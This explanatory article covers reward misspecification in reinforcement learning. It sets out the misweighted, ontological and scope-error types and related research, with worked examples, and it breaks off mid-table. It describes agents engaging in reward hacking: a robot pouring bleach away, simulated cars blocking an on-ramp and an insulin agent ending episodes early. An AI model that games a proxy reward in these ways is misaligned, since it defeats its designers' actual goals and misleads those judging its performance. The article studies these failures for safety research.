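# Types of reward misspecification in experiments: misweighted terms, ontological mismatches and scope errors

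## Proxy rewards, true rewards and the study that named three types

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an artificial agent trains on and the reward that would express what its designer wants, where the mismatch can change which behaviour scores best. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earned higher numbers. Designers can seldom put everything they care about into that number, so they use a simpler measure that usually rises with progress towards their goal. A capable learner may then find ways to raise the number that don't advance the goal, or that damage it.

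Researchers study reward misspecification by deliberately training an agent on a flawed reward, then scoring its behaviour with a second reward that lacks the flaw. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran such experiments in several simulators and sorted their flawed rewards into three types by how each differed from the reward it replaced.

### The vocabulary, with a cleaning robot

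A household robot might have the job of cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its sensors supply observations, and its movements are actions. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. After each action the robot receives a reward, a single number. The return is the total reward over the whole job, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ just below one. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

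Suppose the true reward is one point for each room cleaned, because the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. The installer trains the robot on a proxy reward that gives one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) works through an example with these numbers. Cleaning the attic earns 1 point under both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. A robot choosing between those two jobs will clean the attic, even though the owner would be better off if it cleaned the other two rooms.

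A proxy can be wrong without causing this kind of reversal. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the proxy gives one point for any clean room. The proxy then ranks the attic and bedroom together (two points) above the kitchen alone (one point), but the owner ranks the kitchen higher, at 3 against 2.5. If the kitchen is worth only 2, the proxy is still wrong to score it the same as the attic, but no two sets of rooms are ranked in opposite orders by the proxy and the owner. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* counts a proxy as hackable in this house exactly when such an opposed pair exists.

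Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an example with a cleaning robot. A designer notices that the robot ordinarily uses cleaning supplies in proportion to how well it cleans, and so rewards it for the bleach it consumes. The robot may then pour the bleach down the drain. The correlation was real while the robot was trying to clean, but it broke once the robot was trying to use bleach. A less capable robot might never discover this strategy, so the same flawed reward can look harmless with one learner and fail badly with another.

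### Why experimenters write down a reward the agent never receives

In a real house, nobody has the true reward written down. If the owner could state it exactly, the installer would use it instead of a proxy. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made the same point about real applications in general in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, writing that the behaviour the designer hopes for defines the true reward only implicitly and that neither the agent nor the designer has access to it. An engineer can notice symptoms of a bad proxy but cannot plot the gap between the proxy and the true reward, because there are no values for the true reward.

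Experimenters can get around this by defining the true reward themselves. Leike and colleagues built small grid worlds, at most ten cells by ten, and gave each one a reward function that the agent receives and a "performance function" that it does not. In one of these worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses a point for every step, and a box blocks its way. The performance function is the same reward minus 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall, or minus 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where no one can push it back out. An agent that takes the shortest route and pushes the box into a corner therefore gets a high return, but its performance score is 10 points lower.

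The second function has to stay out of training, because an agent trained on it would be optimising the true reward and there would be no proxy left to test. Leike and colleagues concede that grading an agent on something it could not observe can seem unfair. They reply that safety-critical applications are likely to put agents in this position, and that some algorithms might still find the intended behaviour from an imperfect reward.

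The stipulated true reward, however, is only a formula written for one environment, and the experiment measures how far behaviour departs from that formula. Someone who thinks the formula weighs things badly can disagree about whether the same behaviour was a failure.

Traffic research also separated proxy rewards from true measures of performance before the 2022 study. *Autonomous vehicles for social good* (Vinitsky, 2019) describes a set of traffic-control benchmarks and reports separate scores for the proxy rewards used during training and for the measures that matter for congestion, such as average speed or the number of vehicles leaving a road per hour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises practitioners to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

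Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the gridworlds for language model agents and kept the split between observed and hidden reward. They returned to toy worlds because most recent cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact in large commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, which makes it hard to establish what caused the behaviour or whether a fix removed it.

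### Nine proxies in four simulators

In a paper presented at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations, Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards across four environments. They paired each proxy with a true reward, trained policies on the proxy, and scored them on the true reward. The environments are more complex than gridworlds, and in each the agent must balance several aims.

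The traffic environment uses Flow (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, *Flow*, 2017), a simulator built on SUMO, which models every vehicle individually. The human-driven cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, in which each car accelerates towards a preferred speed and eases off as the gap in front of it closes. A trained policy sets the acceleration of each of the other cars, based on the position and speed of that car and of the vehicles directly ahead and behind. The study used two road layouts. In the merge network, cars from an on-ramp join highway traffic, where, as Vinitsky explained, one aggressive merge can send a shockwave through the cars behind. The bottleneck network narrows from four lanes to two and then to one, a layout that Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) describe as a scaled model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. The study trained the policy with proximal policy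 optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in many small steps and limits how much each step can change it.

In the COVID environment, the agent plays a government. The simulator comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) and models individual people who go to work, school and shops and infect one another. At the end of each simulated day, the agent observes noisy test results and the number of people in hospital, but not the true number of infections. It can then raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions on a five-stage scale. The 2022 study used PPO here too, whereas Kompella and colleagues trained their agent with a different algorithm.

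The original reward in that simulator shows how much judgement goes into such a formula. It is a weighted sum of hospital overload (−0.4) and the severity of restrictions (−0.1), plus a small penalty for changing stage. Under those weights, the penalty for a day with twice as many critical patients as the hospital can hold is four times the penalty for a day at the strictest stage. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the cost of restrictions arbitrary and say real policymakers would replace it with actual economic costs.

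The insulin environment simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, whose body cannot make insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar. Every five minutes the agent observes the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. Its observations don't include when the patient eats. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) developed this version from the UVA/Padova simulator in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the US regulator accepted that simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of insulin-control strategies, which is what descriptions of it as "FDA-approved" refer to. The training algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages exploration by giving the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

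Fox and colleagues ran into their own specification problem. Their reward was the negative of a medical risk score, so every reading lowered the agent's total reward. The agent could therefore score best by ending the simulation early, which happened when the patient's glucose reached a dangerous extreme. They added a penalty of 100,000 points for that outcome to cancel the incentive.

The last environment is the Atari game Riverraid. The agent receives the raw pixels of the screen and picks one of eighteen joystick actions to steer a jet above a river and fire at targets. According to the Farama Foundation's *Riverraid* documentation, the player scores points only by destroying things, from 30 for a tanker up to 500 for a bridge, and loses a jet by crashing or running out of fuel. The study trained its policies with IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their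 experience to a central learner. Riverraid is the most artificial of the four cases because its score serves no purpose outside the game, so the experimenters had to supply any goal beyond scoring.

### The three types and the two terms for failure

A misweighted proxy contains the same terms as the true reward but gives them different relative importance, as when a traffic reward counts both commute time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too lightly. In an ontological mismatch, the proxy uses a different quantity from the true reward to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right quantity over only part of the space, time or cases that matter, as when a city monitors speeds on its highways but not on its local streets.

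Those sentences convey the idea, though borderline proxies need sharper tests. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* introduces the three labels "to help interpret these proxies", meaning the nine constructed for the study. The paper does not derive the types from a theory of reward error or argue that every flawed reward must belong to one of them. Nine examples from four simulators are not enough to show whether the labels suit rewards that other people wrote for other systems.

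The study set out to measure how each proxy behaves as the agent becomes more capable. It calls this capability "optimization power" and defines it as the effective search space of policies available to the agent. No one can count that space directly, so Pan and colleagues changed four things that determine it. The main one was model size, since a larger network can represent more policies. The second was training time, since longer training lets the algorithm search further among them. They also changed action resolution by rounding the self-driving cars' accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finally, they changed the quality of observations by varying the amount of random testing in the COVID simulator, which gave the agent a blurrier or clearer picture of the epidemic.

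The four need not match. A large network trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time may both count as moderately powerful, yet be able to learn quite different policies, so "more optimization power" is best read as referring to whichever of the four the experimenter varied.

A phase transition is a threshold of capability at which the agent's behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. Both changes are required, so a policy that brakes slightly harder with each increase in network size, and loses a little true reward each time, does not qualify however much it loses in total. People who test weaker systems to predict stronger ones can see a steady decline in the trend, but a phase transition can follow a run of results that gave no sign of it. The definition sets no numerical cut-off for "sharply", so identifying a phase transition takes some judgement, and it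 requires looking at the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

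## How to tell which type a proxy belongs to

We can tell which of the three types a flawed reward belongs to by comparing it with the true reward, but the comparison is useful only if the flawed reward was a plausible substitute. For example, a traffic controller rewarded for long journeys would do terribly on commute time, but we would learn nothing from this about how sensible proxies go wrong.

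### Whether the reward is a proxy at all

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers pick a proxy because it seems to track their goal under the behaviour they have in mind. Someone picturing human drivers will find average speed a reasonable stand-in for commute time, because in ordinary traffic faster cars get home sooner. The definition they propose makes that picture explicit with a base policy, a reference behaviour such as a model of human driving. The experimenter runs the base policy, records both rewards for each situation it meets and each action it takes there, and computes their correlation:

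r = E[ (R̃ − J̃)/σ̃ × (R − J)/σ ]

R̃ is the proxy reward and R is the true reward. J̃ and J are their averages under the base policy, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. The expectation E weights later steps less, as the return does. If r is above zero, R̃ is an "r-correlated proxy" for that base policy. The true reward with its sign flipped has r = −1, so it is not an r-correlated proxy.

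The definition doesn't limit how far the two rewards can diverge in situations the base policy never reaches, which is where optimisation is likely to cause problems. Laidlaw and colleagues left this unrestricted on purpose. They object that under the definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward, which real proxies almost never are. Their own definition also accepts proxies that are only weakly correlated with the true reward, even at 0.05.

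The base policy also sets the threshold for reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, or J(π, R) < J(π_base, R). Their base policy for traffic was a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. For insulin they imitated a conventional dosing controller, and for COVID a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used.

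Whether a proxy correlates with the true reward can depend on the reference policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* also reports correlations over 30 runs of a policy, taken either from the first 1% of training or from the point where it earned its highest proxy reward. Speed in the merge network was the only proxy tested there that correlated negatively with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose true reward rises as commute time falls, found a positive correlation for speed in the same kind of network under human-like driving. The two findings are compatible because they describe different drivers, and because the first correlation is across whole runs and the second across single moments. Human-like driving is the better reference for judging whether a designer could sensibly have chosen speed, because a designer would not have a barely trained network in mind when writing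 a traffic reward.

The two papers' criteria can also give different results on whether a policy has failed. Pan and colleagues looked for true reward that drops as the agent becomes more capable, so they compared larger and smaller networks. If a large network did worse than a small one but still beat human-like driving, their 2022 study would record misalignment, but the base-policy criterion would not record hacking. If networks of every size did equally badly and fell below the base policy, the base-policy criterion would record hacking, but the 2022 study would not record misalignment.

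### Weights, quantities and domains

Pan and colleagues define their three types in words. One way to make the definitions precise, which is an interpretation and does not come from their paper, is to write the true reward as a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, measured over a domain D

Each feature f is a quantity such as commute time, and each weight w sets how much a unit of that quantity counts. D is the set of places, times and cases over which the designer cares about that quantity. Misweighting changes only the weights. An ontological mismatch replaces at least one f with another quantity meant to capture the same concept. A scope error keeps the weights and quantities but shrinks D.

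*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a true traffic reward that combines commute time, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front) with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The proxy keeps these weights but replaces commute time with velocity, so it is purely an ontological mismatch. If the proxy instead kept the three original terms, lowering the weight on acceleration to 0.5 would make it misweighted, and counting the terms only near the merge would introduce a scope error.

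Changing a weight does not always misspecify the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified only if it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of outcomes, and multiplying every weight by ten preserves that ordering. Changing one weight can also leave every ranking correct, as with the cleaning robot's kitchen, and the largest error that does so can be calculated. Suppose plan A has a penalty of 10 for commute time and 4 for acceleration, while plan B has penalties of 8 and 7. If the true weights are both 1, A is better, with a total penalty of 14 against 15. If the proxy gives acceleration a weight of 0.5, B wins, at 11.5 against 12. The order switches at a weight of two thirds, so a designer choosing between these two plans could underweight acceleration by 30% and still pick the right one. With more plans to choose from, there are more pairs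 whose order a small error could reverse.

A reward with a single term cannot be misweighted, because changing its weight only rescales it. Liu and colleagues left the insulin environment out of their tests of weighted-sum rewards because the insulin rewards in the version they used have only one term each.

Changing a quantity in the reward also changes its effective weight. If a designer replaces commute time in seconds with speed in metres per second and keeps the weight at 1, the balance against acceleration still shifts. An experimenter can reduce the problem by dividing each feature by its standard deviation under the base policy and comparing the rescaled weights. Otherwise, part of the apparent effect of a wrong quantity may come from a wrong weight.

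The word "ontological" has another use in alignment theory, where "ontology identification" is the problem of locating the things a goal refers to inside an AI system's own model of the world. A designer who wants a system to protect trees faces that problem if nothing in the system's model corresponds neatly to a tree. An ontological mismatch in the 2022 sense doesn't involve this difficulty. The simulator computes both speed and commute time exactly, and the error is in which one the designer put into the reward, whatever concepts the agent's network may have formed.

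With the notation in place, sorting a proxy takes four steps:

1. Before training, write out the terms of the true reward and the concept each one stands for.
2. Pair each term in the proxy with the true term for the same concept.
3. Within each pair, compare the quantity and the domain, and then the weight, which is hard to interpret if either of the others has changed.
4. List any term left without a partner as an omission or an addition.

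The fourth step is needed because the verbal definitions cover terms that differ, and say little about terms that are missing or extra.

### Borderline proxies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* classifies the COVID proxy that omits political cost as ontological. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the true reward gives infections a weight of 10, political cost 10, the level of restrictions 0.1 and the smoothness of changes 0.01. The proxy drops the political term and keeps the other three weights. Algebraically, this is the same as giving political cost a weight of zero, which is an extreme misweighting. The proxy would then be the same type as the study's other COVID proxy, which penalises health costs too lightly and is labelled as misweighting.

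The ontological label is defensible if the concept is something broad, such as good pandemic policy, which the true reward and the proxy measure differently. But if the concept can be that broad, almost any two rewards for the same task fit the label, so the category excludes little.

The proxy that monitors velocity near the merge is labelled a scope error, but the study's stated objective is to minimise commute time and accelerations, so the proxy changes the quantity as well as narrowing the domain. It is a pure scope error when compared with a reward for velocity on all roads. To separate the two changes, an experimenter would need to test commute time and velocity, each measured both everywhere and near the merge. The nine proxies include both velocity versions but not commute time near the merge, so an experimenter cannot use them to isolate the effect of narrowing the domain.

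The study's summary of its proxies gives the Riverraid objective as scoring points while moving smoothly, and describes one proxy, labelled ontological, as including a shooting penalty. By that description, the proxy adds a term that has zero weight in the true reward. Elsewhere, the same paper describes a proxy that rewards staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, with the game score as the true reward. This proxy replaces one quantity with others, so the ontological label fits it much better. Extra terms are common enough to have their own formal treatment. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a misspecified reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what the designer wants, s is a spurious feature that is also rewarded, and α is q's share of the reward.

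The phrase "the same concept" is hard to apply to the insulin proxy. In the 2022 study, the agent minimises health risk and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues reverse this, with health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. A patient may care about both risk and cost, but neither measures the other, so the "ontological" label depends on treating both as measures of how well the treatment serves the patient. The label is also the same for both versions, although the error in the 2022 study costs the patient money and the error in the reversed version endangers the patient's health.

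| Proxy | Label in the 2022 study | Weights | Quantities | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: velocity for commute time | Ontological | Nominally the same | One replaced | Same |
| Traffic: velocity near the merge | Scope | Nominally the same | One replaced | Smaller |
| COVID: no political cost | Ontological | One set to zero | Others the same | Same |
| Riverraid: shooting penalty added | Ontological | One raised from zero | Others the same | Same |
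| Riverraid: survival and restraint for score | Ontological | No direct comparison | Replaced | Same |

### When the label matters

Any of these errors can be described as a misweighting if the list of features is long enough. If the list contains both commute time and velocity, the velocity proxy moves weight from commute time to velocity. If it lists speed on highways and speed on local streets separately, a city that monitors only its highways gives speed on local streets a weight of zero. A proxy's type therefore depends on how someone chose to write the proxy and true rewards. Rewriting the formulas without changing their values can change the type, but it doesn't affect what the agent learns or how it scores.

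A proxy's type matters when someone counts failures by type, but not when an experimenter only wants to know whether one particular proxy fails. The 2022 study has four misweighted proxies, four ontological ones and one scope error. Reclassifying the COVID omission as misweighted would make the split five, three and one. Pan and colleagues report a phase transition for that proxy, so the change would also alter the number of phase transitions counted under each type. With groups this small, a conclusion about which type is more dangerous can rest on a single labelling decision. Experimenters can guard against this by fixing the list of features before training and reporting every component that changed, even when there were two.

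The type of error also affects how a designer can fix it. A designer can correct a bad weight by changing a number, but has to measure something different to fix a wrong quantity, and measure in more places to fix a narrow domain. This suggests a way to classify proxies that omit a term. If the designer already had a figure for political cost but gave it no weight, the error behaves like a misweighting. If nobody was measuring political cost, adjusting the existing weights can't add it to the reward, and calling the error a misweighting would make it sound easier to fix than it is.

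### Other ways of sorting reward errors

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it according to what breaks the link between measure and goal:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest measured value also selects for lucky noise.
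- Extremal: optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when winds exceed what a gauge can register properly.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims exploits the measure, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

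These variants are mechanisms of failure, and a single type of reward error can cause failure through several of them. Calling the velocity proxy an ontological mismatch identifies the substitution of speed for commute time but doesn't explain why speed stopped tracking it. The failure was extremal because the trained cars blocked the on-ramp, putting traffic into a state that human drivers hardly ever produce. It was also causal, since blocking the ramp raised average speed by a means unrelated to shorter journeys. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together. Separating them is still useful for forecasting, because *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal variant as a sharp change that is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, and the reward formula alone doesn't show which to expect.

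Two proxies of the same type, with errors of the same typical size, could still differ greatly in how dangerous they are to optimise, because the distribution of the error matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, optimising the measure does little harm. But if very large errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, a higher score goes with a worse result on the goal among the highest-scoring options.

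Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study only omission. In their model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world, the proxy includes only J of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all L. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any amount above that could be traded for a little more of an attribute the proxy includes.

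Their example is a content recommender whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, with the squares of the four adding up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total value of 16. A proxy that includes only revenue and engagement shifts resources towards them. Total value first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If the shift continues until diversity and well-being reach a floor of zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the total falls to about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

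A second theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall far enough. The theorem assumes a fixed proxy that the agent optimises completely, which no finite training run achieves.

Omission is worth separating from misweighting, even though the algebra treats an omitted term as having a weight of zero. Even a small positive weight can stop the optimiser before an attribute reaches its floor, which a missing term cannot do. The same reasoning applies to scope errors, since the proxy also leaves out speeds on unmonitored streets. The model therefore groups the COVID omission with the highway-only city, although the 2022 labels put them in different types.

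In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 published papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and devised eight sanity checks for a reward. Several of these checks are for errors that the notation of weights, quantities and domains would leave out or fail to distinguish.

One check is whether the proxy contains reward shaping, meaning terms that reward a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, when the designer cares about an outcome, such as arriving safely. Both are features in a weighted sum, but Knox and colleagues point out that trading one real goal against another, at the right weights, can improve the overall result, whereas gaining more of a shaping term can make it worse. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. Even a small shaping reward can do serious damage. In the main example of *Misalignment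 from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate step, and the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at that step and never reaches the goal.

Another way to check whether a reward penalises collisions too lightly is to calculate how likely a trip must be to succeed before driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, a crash scores −40 and staying parked scores 0. If p is the probability of success, the two options are equal when 10p − 40(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.8. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward even if nearly one trip in five ends in a crash. For 10-kilometre trips with crashes at the halfway point, that is one collision every 45 kilometres. Knox and colleagues could make this calculation for nine published rewards, one of them from a racing game. Seven gave a drive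 that crashes halfway a higher score than leaving the car parked, and none of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

Telling missing attributes from redundant ones requires further checks. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice and so overweights it. Comparing the terms one at a time would not reveal this, because each may be the right quantity at a sensible weight.

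The remaining checks cover loopholes that show up in trained behaviour, trial-and-error tuning, and incomplete descriptions of the task, including the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode. Those conditions matter because they can make a reward fail even when its terms are acceptable. For example, the insulin agent of Fox and colleagues could score best by ending the simulation early.

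The checks also work where nobody has written down a true reward, since several need only a judgement people readily agree on, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one. However, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic validation instead.

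## Building and testing misweighted proxies

To build a misweighted proxy, an experimenter copies the true reward and changes only one coefficient. The simulator, training algorithm, episode length and discount factor stay the same. The experimenter then trains one group of agents on the altered reward and another on the true reward, and scores both on the true reward. Without the second group, a low score caused by poor training could be mistaken for an effect of the changed weight. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) made a similar check after shortening training to save time, and confirmed that agents trained on the true reward still came within a standard deviation of the best achievable return.

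### The four misweighted proxies of the 2022 study

Pan and colleagues built two misweighted proxies for traffic, one that penalises acceleration too lightly and another that underpenalises lane changes. Their COVID proxy underweights the cost to health, and their Riverraid proxy underweights smooth movement. Only the lane-change proxy led to misalignment as the neural networks grew, with a phase transition.

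The paper describes how the trained cars behave under the velocity proxy but not under the lane-change proxy. Its summary of the traffic objective mentions only commute time and acceleration, so the true reward must also include a lane-change penalty that the summary omits. The lane-change proxy probably comes from the bottleneck network, where drivers have several lanes.

The three negative results are only partly reassuring. To test anomaly detectors, Pan and colleagues also labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic. In the merge network, they labelled 7 of the 10 policies for the misweighted proxy as problematic. By elimination, this should be the acceleration proxy. One author assigned the labels by comparing each policy's true reward with that of the others, and the set excludes ambiguous cases. A policy could therefore count as problematic even if true reward showed no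 downward trend with policy network size, for example because small networks did badly too. The Riverraid result is also mixed, because longer training on that proxy lowered the true reward.

### How large the errors were

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) prints no coefficients, so a reader can't tell whether "underpenalize" means cutting a weight by a tenth or by nine tenths. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) print formulas for two of the true rewards, which they credit to the 2022 study. The COVID reward has the same weights as the version that Liu and colleagues describe, except that the weight on changing stage is 0.02 instead of 0.01. The traffic reward has weights of 1 on keeping vehicles near a target speed, 0.1 on headway and 1 on acceleration. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic and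 COVID simulators, but their proxies replace or omit a quantity instead of misweighting one. None of these papers gives the four altered weights.

The accounts therefore differ even on the true weights. The higher figure for changing stage matches the coefficient that Kompella and colleagues used in the original simulator. Anyone who repeats the experiment with one version and compares the scores with results from the other accidentally introduces a small misweighting.

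The weights are easier to judge as exchange rates. In the 2026 COVID formula, an extra percentage point of the population in critical condition adds a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, the same as a day at the strictest stage. Halving the health weight would make the penalty for that day equal to the penalty for two percentage points. Reporting the error this way lets readers decide whether a sensible designer could have made it.

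A wrong weight can also have no effect. The traffic formula penalises acceleration only when its average size exceeds 0.1. If the trained cars stay below that threshold, the penalty is zero whatever its weight, and reducing the weight changes nothing unless it makes rougher driving worthwhile. This could explain why the acceleration proxy seemed harmless, although the published results don't show whether it does.

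*Optimal non-pharmaceutical intervention policy for Covid-19 epidemic via neuroevolution algorithm* (2021) reports a sweep over two reward weights in a separate COVID model, one on intensive-care overflow and one on the cost of control measures. The overflow penalty is zero until intensive care is full. Every overflow weight tested was high enough to keep the best strategies below capacity, so changing it made little difference. When the weight on control costs rose above about 0.0001, the best policy became one of two extremes, either suppressing the outbreak as early as possible or not intervening.

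### Why a wrong weight gives the wrong compromise

Suppose the true reward is a sum of positively weighted terms, with penalties written as negative quantities. A policy is wasteful if another policy does at least as well on every term and better on at least one. The remaining policies form the trade-off frontier, and choosing among them means giving up some of one term to gain some of another.

If the proxy keeps the same terms and all its weights are positive, its best policy must lie on this frontier. Otherwise, another policy could do better on one term and no worse on the rest, and would earn a higher proxy reward. A perfect optimiser of a misweighted proxy therefore makes the wrong trade-off between terms, but it never sacrifices one term without gaining on another. Its behaviour may not look odd to an observer, because it would be ideal for someone with different priorities.

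The frontier argument doesn't limit how much true reward an agent can lose by choosing the wrong compromise. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, and the true reward is benefit minus cost. The proxy is benefit minus w times cost, so the correct weight is w = 1.

| Policy | Benefit | Cost | True reward | The proxy's best policy when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | w is above 0.5 |
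| B | 12 | 6 | 6 | w is between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| C | 13 | 16 | −3 | w is below 0.1 |

The agent's choice switches where two options have equal proxy rewards. A and B tie when 10 − 2w = 12 − 6w, which gives w = 0.5, and B and C tie when 12 − 6w = 13 − 16w, which gives w = 0.1. Cutting the cost weight from 1 to 0.51 therefore leaves the true reward unchanged, but cutting it from 0.11 to 0.09 moves the agent from B to C and lowers the true reward from 6 to −3.

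The same example can produce a phase transition without any change of weight. With w fixed at 0.05, the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 9.9, 11.7 and 12.2. If a small network can learn only A, a medium one can also learn B, and a large one can learn all three, then proxy reward rises with size while true reward falls from 8 to 6 to −3. At w = 0.6, all three networks would choose A. A negative result like the one for the COVID health proxy could therefore mean that the altered weight did not make a worse policy optimal under the proxy, or that it did but no network in the experiment could find that policy.

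Jumps like these need a gap between the available policies. Suppose instead that the agent can choose any level of effort x, with benefit 2√x and cost x. The proxy 2√x − wx is highest where its slope, 1/√x − w, is zero, so x = 1/w². The true reward there is

2/w − 1/w² = 1 − (1/w − 1)².

The true reward is 1 at the correct weight, about 0.99 at w = 0.9, 0.94 at w = 0.8 and zero at w = 0.5. Small errors reduce it very little because it is nearly flat around its peak. Large errors reduce it far more than in the three-policy example because the agent can keep adding effort. The true reward falls gradually as w decreases, reaching −80 at w = 0.1, and has no lower bound.

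Both examples obey the same bound. Let the truly best policy have benefit b and cost c, and the proxy's choice have benefit b′ and cost c′. Since the proxy ranks its own choice at least as high, b′ − wc′ ≥ b − wc. Rearranging gives

(b − c) − (b′ − c′) ≤ (1 − w)(c′ − c).

A wrong weight on a cost reduces the true reward by at most the error in the weight times the extra cost. A separate safeguard that caps the cost, such as a maximum insulin dose, also caps this loss.

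### What training and ranking tests can miss

These calculations assume that training finds the proxy's best policy, which it may not. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a reward error confined to outputs the starting policy rarely produces has a negligible effect on policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, over a limited training time. The proof doesn't carry over directly to misweighting, because changing a weight alters the reward for almost every outcome, including common ones. But whether an experiment finds any reward hacking can still depend on the starting policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill used a gridworld in which the proxy rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler instead of watering tomatoes. They started training from random network weights because they saw no reward hacking otherwise. An experimenter who tests a misweighted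 proxy from a single, well-behaved starting policy could likewise miss a failure.

Experimenters can also screen weights before training by comparing how two rewards rank the same recorded runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill do this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. For policies A, B and C, the coefficient is 1 at w = 0.6, 1/3 at w = 0.3 and −1 at w = 0.09.

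They used the coefficient to score rewards written by a language model. When the model was given a detailed description of the three-term traffic reward, including its trade-offs, its rewards averaged only 0.17. Its rewards averaged 1.00 when the traffic reward was mean speed alone. This suggests that weighted sums are harder to write correctly, although the errors could be in the terms as well as the weights.

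The result of a ranking test depends on which runs it includes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill used runs from agents training on the true reward, and such agents may never try the behaviour that a bad proxy would favour. If the recorded runs include A and B but not C, the test cannot reveal the switch at w = 0.1.

### A small reward for an intermediate step

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, presents an apparent counterexample to the view that misweighting is a mild kind of error. Its agent moves between three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1 and a goal worth a large reward M. The agent can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state reaches the step only with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Moving from the step always reaches the goal. The agent can stay at the step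 indefinitely, but it can't stay at the goal and returns from there to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves waits about 100 time steps in the common state, then spends one at the intermediate step and one at the goal. Its total reward is 99 over 102 time steps, or about 0.97 per time step, the best possible average. The proxy reward is M/20, or 5, at the intermediate step and equals the true reward elsewhere.

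| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
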